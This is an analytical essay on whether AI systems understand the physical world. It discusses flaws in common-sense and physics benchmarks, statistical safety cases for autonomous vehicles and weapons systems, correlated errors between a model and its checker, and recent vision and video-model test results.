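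Tang's explanation fits the idea that networks learn shortcuts first. Walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, and a network would learn that from text about short trips. The shortcut fails only when it is the boat that needs to get there. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type and 95% on questions about exponential growth, which people often find hard but textbooks explain repeatedly.

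BrainBench also supports the optimists, because GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, 31 points more than GPT-4o. But no people took the test, so Tang's claim that the questions are trivially easy for humans is untested.

### Faults in the tests

The boat question illustrates the optimists' complaint about many reported failures. Tang's answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. But a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail, so a sensible owner might walk over first to ask about a tow, and a model that said so would be marked wrong.

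A 2024 study co-written by Marcus concluded that language models do badly at understanding even simple English statements. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) found those statements far from simple. In one, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed Alice, and Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice. The question is whether, "in this context", Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, because nobody is said to have kissed her, but many readers will assume that someone kissed her back. Kissing, hugging and greeting are usually mutual, and 40% of the questions were about them. Both people and the weaker models made more mistakes on these questions.

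The original study reported that people answered correctly about 90% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues suspected that these people had looked back at the statement after reading the question, so they gave the same puzzles to 120 people. The half who saw the statement and question together scored 85.2%, while the half who could not go back to the statement scored 73.0%. On one-word answers, Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model, scored 76% and GPT-4 scored 81%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, got everything right.

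Whether GPT-4 beat people depends on which human score is fairer. Goldberg and colleagues prefer 73%, because people normally understand a sentence without rereading it. But a language model can use the whole statement while it produces its answer, so people who could reread the statement seem the closer match, and they scored higher than GPT-4. Both human scores were below o1's.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that the original study had marked about a quarter of the models' free-form replies too harshly or wrongly. When they compared the probabilities that Meta's Llama-2-70B gave to the right and wrong answers, the right answer had the higher probability on every question. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), concludes that the models' apparent weaknesses may come from the design of the task and from assumptions about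 people.

Other tests have overestimated people too. In 2024 Philip, who created SimpleBench and makes the AI Explained videos, wrote that English speakers could score over 90% on it, but the measured figure was 83.7%. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, listed people at 100%, though *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from the makers' own technical report that the figure should be about 53%. ARC-AGI-3 at first used the second-best human player as its standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this turned out too strict, because one unlucky early choice could spoil a player's score. A model that falls short of such a standard may still do better than most people.

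Optimists also object to scoring models without letting them reason first. The evidence is mixed. On BrainBench, letting GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 reason first raised each model's score by only about three points. GPT-5.4 got better at social hints and worse at everyday physics, but each group has just five questions, and a 27-point swing is about four answers.

### What the scores leave open

Flawed tests can also inflate models' scores. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the story from every HellaSwag question, leaving only the four endings. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. One version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, was right on about 92% of questions with the story and 70% without it, where guessing would score 25%. The wrong endings were often so badly written that the story hardly mattered. In one, the advice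 for improving a car seat is "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". The climb from under 50% to 95% therefore partly reflects how well models spot bad writing. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already asked whether high scores on SWAG and the Winograd schemas would show common sense at all.

SimpleBench's questions are better, but its standard instructions tell the model that it is an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a strong hint to ignore the arithmetic and think about the hot pan. The model also chooses from six options that include the right answer. A robot in a kitchen gets neither the hint nor the options.

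Nine people are also too few to settle who is ahead. They answered 25 questions each, or 225 in all. Even if every answer were independent of the others, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048

or nearly five percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because some people are simply better at such questions than others. Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points over people is well inside it. The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% in two years is far too large to explain this way.

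Sceptics worry most that published failures end up, with their answers, in later training data. Tang's boat puzzle is a variation on a puzzle that had already gone viral, in which most of 53 models advised walking to a nearby car wash. A later model might solve the boat puzzle without having learned anything about boats. SimpleBench keeps most of its questions private for this reason, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar trick questions.

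New questions are the best way to check that models have not simply memorised the answers. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new elementary questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five current models had got wrong at least once. By November the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, which is hard to explain by leaked answers. However, only 16 of the 544 questions are about everyday physics, and 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved reading pictures. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) also illustrates this weakness. Noticing which mugs on a table have no steam rising from them is a different ability from solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, which models had helped to do by 2026.

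Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four closely related versions. The five best models' average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions correctly on repeated attempts. Each of these models answered every set of four correctly at least once, so the lower score reflects inconsistent use of knowledge the models contained.

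## The case that tested reliability matters more than understanding

An engineer responsible for safety wants to know how often a model gives wrong answers and in what conditions. It matters little to the engineer whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but only sometimes uses it, since both lead to wrong answers.

Navies already rely on a machine with no common sense. The Phalanx, which first went to sea in 1980, is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) says it can find, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then assess whether the target was destroyed, without human help. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that such guns respond faster than people can, which matters when a missile may be only seconds away. The Navy trusts the Phalanx because it has one narrow job and because engineers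 have tested it with simulations and live firing. Airlines trust autopilots for much the same reasons.

### Errors with and without common sense

That trust has sometimes been misplaced. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes how a Phalanx gun on a nearby ship, set to fire automatically, locked on to the chaff and sprayed the Missouri with cannon fire. A sailor who had watched the launch would have known that the cloud was chaff.

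But in 1996 it was people who aimed a Phalanx at the wrong thing. A Japanese destroyer's crew was supposed to fire at a target towed by a US Navy plane, but in clear weather they locked on to the plane instead, as The War Zone's *The Last Time a Japanese Warship Shot Down a U.S. Navy Plane* recounts. The Gulf War produced many such mistakes, some when gunners couldn't see well enough for common sense to help much. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* reported that six of the 35 died when one US armoured unit fired on another in heavy rain and darkness.

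Engineers conclude that the fair comparison is between a machine's error rate and a person's. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, attributes more than 90% of US crashes to human error. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. The choice of which people to compare with therefore matters, since a car that only matched the average would be matching a group that includes drunk drivers. New United Nations rules set a higher standard, that of a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

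### What a manufacturer has to show

In June 2026, UN News reported that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The rules follow the method that engineers use for other dangerous machines.

A manufacturer starts by defining the operating domain, the conditions in which the system may run. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* lists road type, speed, weather and geographic zone among them. The system has to stay off outside those limits. A taxi company that has never tested its cars in snow can therefore exclude snow, instead of relying on the cars to work out how to handle it.

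The next step is hazard analysis. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could prevent the harm. The worst hazards get the strictest checks. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that ISO 26262 deals with faults. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough. If a camera system mistook a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist, that error would fall under ISO 21448, as would many other failures of common sense.

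The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must show that the simulation is realistic enough for its results to count. The car also needs a safe fallback. In one common design, a "doer" plans the driving, a "checker" can reject the plan, and a fallback system brings the car to a safe stop. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars and report serious incidents.

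All this goes into a safety case, a set of claims, each backed by an argument and evidence. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at night, with track results as evidence. The drafts relied more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to a March 2026 meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules. That leaves a lot to the judgment of assessors, who must decide how much testing is enough, though not whether the car understands what a pedestrian is.

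### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital robot makes n deliveries without hitting anyone. If its true chance of hitting someone is p on each delivery, and the deliveries are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher p would make the clean record less likely still. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

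and because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

A robot that hits someone more than once in 1,000 deliveries on average would have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 deliveries without an accident. Completing 3,000 without one therefore supports the claim that the robot hits someone at most once in 1,000 deliveries, although it does not make that claim 95% probable.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars, with one mile as one trial. American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so

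n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious outcomes.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

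The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A driverless car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of covering it without one. A car ten times safer would have about a 75% chance. After a single death, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is low enough, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

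In 2016 this seemed to rule out proving safety by driving, but fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The target has also changed a little. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the human death rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.4 the formula requires 214 million miles. But Waymo drove its miles after release, in several cities and with software that kept changing. Those miles are better evidence about injuries than about deaths, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that injuries were less frequent than with human drivers in an early comparison.

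### Evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let an assessor also count what is already known about the design. If she is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, her odds are 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for her to be 95% confident.

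Zhao and colleagues make the worst assumption consistent with her doubt, which is that the car, if it isn't that safe, is only just worse than a human driver and therefore hard to catch out. Each death-free mile then raises the odds by a factor of about 1 + 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two death rates per mile. The distance she needs is

n = ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

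If she had been only 10% confident, her odds would have started at 1 to 9, and the answer would be

n = ln(19 × 9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 476 million miles

Two careful assessors can therefore disagree about whether the same clean record is enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early confidence could come from a simple safety system that does not use machine learning, such as one that only stops the car, because engineers know how to verify such systems. 90% confidence in a large neural network that nobody can interpret seems harder to justify.

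### When use stops resembling the test

All these figures hold only if the miles driven after the test are like those driven during it. On the same day that the Phalanx hit the Missouri, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024), in a study of military accidents, cites the official report, which attributed the failure to a software problem. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown until the system was looking for the missile in the wrong place. Its designers had expected crews to run it for only a few hours at a time.

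The trials also have to be independent. A thousand cars that drive through the same dry summer with the same software provide much less evidence than an equal number of independent miles would. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, her worst-case confidence in the system rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long run of successes starts to suggest a long spell of easy conditions, which an unsafe system could also survive. They add that their results apply only until the next major software update or change of environment.

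A failure rate measured in testing can be far too low when an enemy chooses the conditions. A targeting system might fail only when smoke, low sun and one type of lorry occur together, as they did in one of every 10,000 test cases. Its measured failure rate would be 0.01%. An enemy who discovered the weakness could park that type of lorry in smoke every evening, and the failure rate in those attacks would approach 100%, even though the system hadn't changed. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the adversary as "actively conspiring against success". Testers can play the enemy to find and fix such weaknesses, but they can't get a failure rate this way because no one knows how often the real enemy will find a weakness they missed.

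### Checking one model with another

A tempting remedy is to have a second model check the first. Suppose each is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of cases. Out of 10,000 decisions, the first model gets 500 wrong and the checker misses only 25 of them.

Now suppose that four fifths of each model's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a shadow that looks like a solid object. Both are then wrong together in

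0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

or 4% of cases. The remaining errors, 1% for each model, coincide so rarely that they hardly matter. The checker now misses about 400 of the 500 mistakes, although its own accuracy is exactly the same as before. Models that learned from much the same text and video may well share causes of failure, and in BrainBench three questions defeated every model on every attempt. Engineers who want to rely on a second model therefore have to run both on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

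A checker that works differently from a camera-based model, such as a radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead, is likely to share fewer of its errors. But UNIDIR warns that backup systems can also cause accidents, by adding hidden interactions and encouraging people to take more risks. Autopilots have been involved in accidents even when working correctly, for instance because the pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing, so the error rate that matters is that of the pilots and the autopilot together.

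Measuring a checker's errors is also difficult. If the checker brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation. This is a counterfactual question, the top level of Pearl's ladder of causation, so even people who care only about error rates need a causal model of the road, though the model doesn't have to be in the car.

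### Reliability in untested cases

Those who think understanding matters can point to the driving test. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour. By the arithmetic above, ten miles without a death rules out little more than a rate of one death every four miles. Yet the learner may then drive alone, in snow and in cities she has never visited, because the examiner can assume she knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. On this view, understanding makes a driver reliable in situations that nobody tested. Engineers can answer that the examiner's assumption also rests on statistics, drawn from the records of millions of earlier learners, and that a new kind of machine has no such record.

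Missy Cummings, the engineer who called machine learning brittle, says in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that generative AI is highly unsuitable for weapons because it lacks reliable reasoning and cannot reliably check its own work. But her practical conclusion is close to the engineers' own. She recommends strict testing on physical ranges rather than a ban, because simulation alone could miss hidden ways of failing.

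Zhao and colleagues' calculations show how much testing an assessor could avoid by knowing that a system will stay safe in a new place. Suppose the car in their example has completed its 69 million death-free miles in one city, and the company wants to move it to another. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. Evidence that the car has a sound causal model of driving might justify 99% confidence, if such models do keep cars reliable in new places.

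Researchers could test whether understanding helps a system stay reliable in new conditions. They would choose several driving systems with the same failure rate in familiar conditions, score each on how well it predicts the effects of changes it has never seen, and then move them all to a city with different weather and road habits. Deaths would be too rare to compare, so researchers would count how often a safety driver had to take over to prevent a crash. If the higher-scoring systems stayed reliable and the others didn't, assessors would have a reason to give credit for understanding. If the scores didn't predict which systems stayed reliable, assessors could judge reliability in the new city only by testing the systems there for more miles.

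## What current systems get right and wrong about the physical world

The strongest language models can now solve most physics problems that are clearly stated, although their published scores long suggested otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions and answers behind such scores on six tests and found that most of the supposed mistakes were faults in the tests.

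Some of the failures were marking errors. In one problem, a rope ties three touching balls together, a fourth identical ball of weight P sits on top, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the marking program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit. Other questions left out a necessary assumption or had a wrong answer in the key. On the three tests that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model for only four of the 152 failures they checked.

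| Test | Questions before and after the check | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 100, then 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of materials) | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The corrected score for Humanity's Last Exam is the least convincing of these. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and they dropped the flawed ones. The model got about 96 of 202 questions right before the check and about 91 of the remaining 116 after it, so the score rose because they removed failed questions. Flawed questions that the model happened to get "right" stayed in. On CMT-Benchmark, by contrast, the physicists dropped one question and repaired 29, and right answers rose from about 31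 to 43.

A written physics problem includes only the objects that matter, while the viewer of a photograph has to work out which ones do.

### Questions people answer at a glance

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026, tests models on 522 questions about everyday scenes, chosen from 3,466 in three rounds of review. Reviewers threw out a question if zooming in would make the answer obvious, if it required specialist knowledge, or if they could not all agree on the answer. Models reply in their own words, so they cannot work backwards from a list of options. Claude Opus 5 checks each reply against the facts a correct answer must contain. When models from two other companies did the marking, they agreed with Claude more than 95% of the time.

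The human score of 93.1%, against 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, comes from twenty people. It is high partly because the reviewers dropped any question they disagreed on. But people still got 85.7% right on the 63 questions where they said they were unsure.

GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without the pictures. Most of its remaining correct answers were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of or behind another boat. It answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts.

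| What the question is about | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before, what is causing this, what comes next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Space, fit and hidden things | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| People's intentions, roles and manners | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Patterns, and the consequences of a change | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

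Questions about people were the hardest group for 21 of the 25 models, which averaged 24.4% on them and 34.1% on the rest. Video was harder than still pictures for 23 of the 25.

Scores are rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30.0% and GPT-6 Sol 31.2%, but GPT-6.1 Sol got 46.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus went from 23.5% (version 4.8) to 30.5% (version 5) and then 44.6% (version 5.5). The margins of error, about four points either way, are too small to explain the latest jump in each series. A few more jumps of that size would close the gap with people, if the remaining questions are no harder than the ones models already answer correctly.

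The mistakes are often strange. When asked whether the chains between a team of horses and a plough were bearing the plough's weight, GPT-6 Astra answered that they hung slack, though they were straight and taut. It also answered that the letter T on a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down, apparently because the T appears above the stop sign in the photograph. GPT-6 Sol was asked what a small robot, pictured upside down with its wheels in the air, would need in order to move by itself. It suggested power and a program for the motors, but not turning the robot over.

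A few of the expected answers are debatable. For example, the person paying least attention to a meeting is supposed to be a woman looking down, but she could be taking notes. Such cases can't explain a 40-point gap, because the human test-takers were graded against the same answer key.

### Poor sight or poor understanding

When a model describes a taut chain in a picture as slack, the cause may be a lack of knowledge about chains or a misreading of the picture. If the problem is perception, better training on images might fix it fairly soon, and sceptics of deep learning would need other evidence that these systems lack causal models.

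Guo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to sort 8,573 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failures to infer something the picture only implies, and 5% to faulty reasoning from the right facts. This method is too weak to establish that perception is the main problem, because Claude worked from the question, the expected answer and the wrong answer, apparently without the picture. For example, GPT-6 Sol's answer "power and a program" doesn't show whether the model failed to detect that the robot was upside down, or detected this but inferred nothing from it.

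The boundaries between the categories are also doubtful. "Missed the decisive cue", which accounts for 21% of the errors, is classed as failed inference, though it sounds like a failure of perception. Reclassifying it would raise perception's share from 53% to 74%. Two other errors are classed as perception: misjudging whether something fits, and assuming that objects that overlap in the picture are aligned in space. Both depend on a grasp of how objects fill space, and removing them from the original 53% would leave 32%.

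In the same analysis, using a second model to check the first would often have been no help, because at least five of the 24 models failed 503 of the 522 questions. On those questions, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same labelled cause. Part of this agreement comes from the questions, since errors on a question about whether two more books will fit on a shelf are mostly about size.

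Experiments that change what a model can see provide better evidence. On 388 of the questions, Guo and colleagues let four models work as agents that could crop, enlarge and measure the pictures. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of the four, reached 59.3%. Across the four models, missed cues fell from 154 to 110. When GPT-6 Astra received up to 500 frames of each video instead of 10, its score on the video questions rose by 17.9 points. So a good part of the models' difficulty is perceptual, and closer inspection or more frames can reduce it.

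Errors about depth barely fell, from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture adds no depth to it, but people can usually judge depth in the same picture from shadows, perspective and the normal sizes of things. Using those cues requires a fair amount of knowledge about the world, so these errors may reflect a lack of understanding.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) presents ActiveVision, a test that involves almost no physics. Its 85 items cover 17 types of task, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other, counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and counting the fabric shapes that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per item. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 types. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

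The errors suggest that the models don't search images closely. The more there was to count, the larger the share they missed. On path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and no model completed a path without error in 18 full runs of the test. When comparing two panels, they tended to answer "no difference", as would be expected if they hadn't examined the panels closely. More reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% at its lowest reasoning setting to 10.6% at its highest, which cost almost a hundred times more per item.

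Models that could write and run their own image-processing programs scored higher, up to 50.6% for Fable 5, but took 12 to 15 minutes per item. Their programs also failed in ways a person would notice at once. In a hedge maze, one program labeled a shaded piece of hedge as a path, and the model accepted a route through it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't tell when its code is wrong if it is unable to see.

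The tasks were chosen so that no short description of the picture could capture them, which puts models that turn an image into a fixed set of tokens at a disadvantage. Five items per type is also very few, and the comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or other models from the autumn. Still, a model that cannot follow a rope across a photograph will misjudge which load the rope is carrying, even if it knows a lot about ropes.

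### Working out what happened from inside the machine

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 20 virtual devices, using tidy simulated images and a good deal of physics. The model gets seven images from inside a device and a description of how the device works, but it can't see the controls. It has to name every control operated at each of six steps. One device is a vehicle cabin containing balloons, balls and a pendulum. When a car speeds up, a pendulum swings backwards and a helium balloon tips forwards, so a model can infer the car's motion from the contents of the cabin.

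Effects can persist from one step to the next, and two controls may act at once. An answer counts only if all six steps are right.

| Model | One step | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 81.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.5% | 21.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (best open-weight model) | 38.4% | 12.5% |

The main results compare models only with each other, so it is hard to say whether 68% is better or worse than an attentive person would do. The relation between the two columns is more informative. If GPT-6.1 Sol had an 83.7% chance at every step and its errors were independent, it would get all six right in

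0.837⁶ ≈ 0.34

or 34% of cases. It managed twice that. Its errors must therefore bunch together, with many episodes that it follows from beginning to end and others in which it goes wrong repeatedly. That is roughly what one would expect of a system that has worked out how some of the devices behave and not others. More reasoning helped it too. In a separate comparison, its six-step score was 59.5% at low effort and 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse.

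Lin and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 9,000 episodes from the same devices. Training raised its score on single steps from 23.7% to 86.8%, slightly above GPT-6.1 Sol's. A test made only of single steps would have ranked the small model first, but it scored only 31.8% on six steps. One training method improved its single-step answers but made its six-step answers worse. A model can apparently learn what each control usually looks like without learning to track what has already happened.

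Even here, some errors began with visual perception. In one device, sliding a sheet of insulating material into place makes two metal leaves close. The untrained Qwen model got this rule right but treated half-open leaves as a sign that the sheet was fully in.

These results suggest that poor visual perception is a larger problem than poor physical reasoning in models from 2026. These models reason well about physical causes when given the relevant facts in words or clean pictures, but badly when they have to extract those facts from an ordinary photograph. Depth is the main exception, and a large one, because almost everything a robot or a car does depends on knowing where things are.

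### What surprises a video model

Networks that learn by predicting video might do better, since their training videos show things falling, rolling and colliding. Yann LeCun based his case for this approach partly on V-JEPA. Earlier work that Xu and Cai cite found that V-JEPA models trained on large collections of natural video were sensitive to impossible events, as measured by their prediction errors.

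Some of that success may have come from a flaw in the test. The computer rendering of IntPhys, a standard set of possible and impossible clips, contained a shortcut. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues rebuilt the set without it in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026). The best models they tested on the new set, including several sizes of V-JEPA 2, got about 71% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing.

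Averaging over the whole frame can mislead as well, as it did for the pair of clips that Xu and Cai scored at 0.0691 where the impossible event happened and −0.0169 overall. Suppose that the event covered 5% of the patches, which is an invented figure. The average over the other 95%, x, must then satisfy

0.05 × 0.0691 + 0.95 × x = −0.0169

so x ≈ −0.0214. Away from the event, the model found the possible clip slightly harder to predict than the impossible one. That difference is less than a third as large as the surprise at the event, but it covers 19 times the area.

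In another pair, the score was −0.0318 at the event and +0.0007 overall. The model's surprise score was lower for the impossible event than for the possible one, but the usual method still counted the pair as correct.

These differences can change the conclusion about a model. One V-JEPA model was trained on video from head-mounted cameras worn by three small children. On clips that test whether objects move along continuous paths, it scored about 80% by the usual method but 54%, close to guessing, when only the place of the violation counted. A larger model, trained on some two million videos, scored about 68% by the first method and 73% by the second. All four models in the study scored below 50% on clips that test whether a moving object keeps its direction, whichever way Xu and Cai measured it.

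They suggest that a model might have lower prediction error on the impossible clip because it contains less movement. The model has to predict the ball's motion if it rolls out from behind the screen, but only an empty floor if it has vanished, which is easier. They have not tested this explanation, but if it is right, a model can do badly on a prediction-error test for a reason unrelated to what it has learned about how objects behave.

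IntPhys 2, a newer set of 506 pairs, has more realistic scenes and includes moving cameras. People get 96.4% right. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 57.5% for V-JEPA 2, 55.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 53.8% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and multimodal models, at least, have improved a great deal since.

*GEOPHYS* also describes a method that scores 93.3% on IntPhys 2 without any training on video. It uses four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so a clip becomes a path from point to point. The path tends to be jerkier when the clip shows an impossible event. For each pair of clips, the method uses whichever network gives the strongest signal.

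Singly, the four networks score only 59% to 62%. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one was right about a given pair would be about

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

so reaching 93.3% means that the strongest signal comes from a correct network almost every time there is one. That is a surprising result, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it. Even if it holds up, Internò and colleagues do not believe that their networks represent physics. A clip played backwards traces the same path, so the method cannot tell a glass shattering from fragments flying together to form a glass. High scores on these tests are therefore possible without anything that deserves the name of intuitive physics.

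### Video that a model makes up

Programs that generate video have to show what happens next. LikePhys tests their grasp of physics indirectly, using 650 pairs of simulated clips in which one clip is physically possible and the other is not. It measures which clip in each pair a generator rates as more likely. Twelve generators scored between 39% and 56%, and guessing would score 50%.

The averages hide some consistent errors. On clips of a waving flag, eight of the twelve generators scored 23% or less, so they rated the impossible flag as more likely in over three quarters of the pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the generators must have rated something in the impossible clips as more typical than correct physics.

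PhysicsIQ is a more direct test. A video generator gets the first three seconds of a filmed event and produces the next five, and a program compares where and when things move in the generated video and the real film. MAGI-1, a large open generator, scored 50.0. Internò and colleagues had it produce 16 continuations of each film and used their jerkiness measure to select one, which raised the score to 64.5. Selecting by comparison with the real film would have raised it to 72.9.

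The best of the generator's 16 attempts was often closer to reality than its usual output, but it still fell well short. Both tests used older, mostly open generators, and the newest commercial systems may do better. The weakness is serious for planning, though, because a robot that chose its actions by generating videos of the outcome would have to pick the most accurate of the 16 without real footage to compare them with.

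### The ball under the cup

People also use sound to follow what objects are doing. Villar-Corrales and colleagues introduced IntPhys-X, a test that requires both sight and sound, alongside their own network. A typical item has a silent clip of a drummer and two recordings, one with two strokes and one with three. People averaged 94.8% on the basic items, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.3%.

Frame rate explains some of this gap. Many models receive only a few frames of video per second. When people watched at two frames per second, their score for matching simulated sounds to the moment of impact fell from 95.0% to 72.1%. But they still got 88.1% of the simulated counting items right at that frame rate, while Gemini 4 Argon got 55.8%.

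The same model scored 79.0% at matching real recordings to an object's material, but 58.5% on simulated pairs that differed only in material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that the model recognises a familiar object and recalls how it usually sounds, which would work for an ordinary wine glass but fail for a plastic one.

The hardest items are a version of the cup game, in which a ball sits under one of several cups. A model first learns which sound goes with which movement, then hears a series of sounds and has to say where everything ended up. People got 84.4% right, and no model did better than chance. On an easier game in which characters move around a grid, Gemini 4 Argon scored 60.9%, and 75.7% after a hint that it only had to count the sounds. Counting doesn't help with the cups because the order of the moves matters. Tracking a hidden object is among the earliest abilities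 that psychologists attribute to babies, although this version also requires a memory for sounds that no baby would have.

### Finding the way to the next room

Robots need predictions that are good enough to act on. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested whether a system could make such predictions in simulated houses. The system plans much as LeCun proposes, with a picture or a sound as its goal, and replans every second.

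The system reached 92.0% of goals that were about two seconds' walk away. A simulated robot that kept walking regardless of the goal reached 51.7% of them, because many were roughly straight ahead. The system's success rate was 1.7% for goals in other rooms, 5 to 10 metres away, and zero for goals 10 to 25 metres away.

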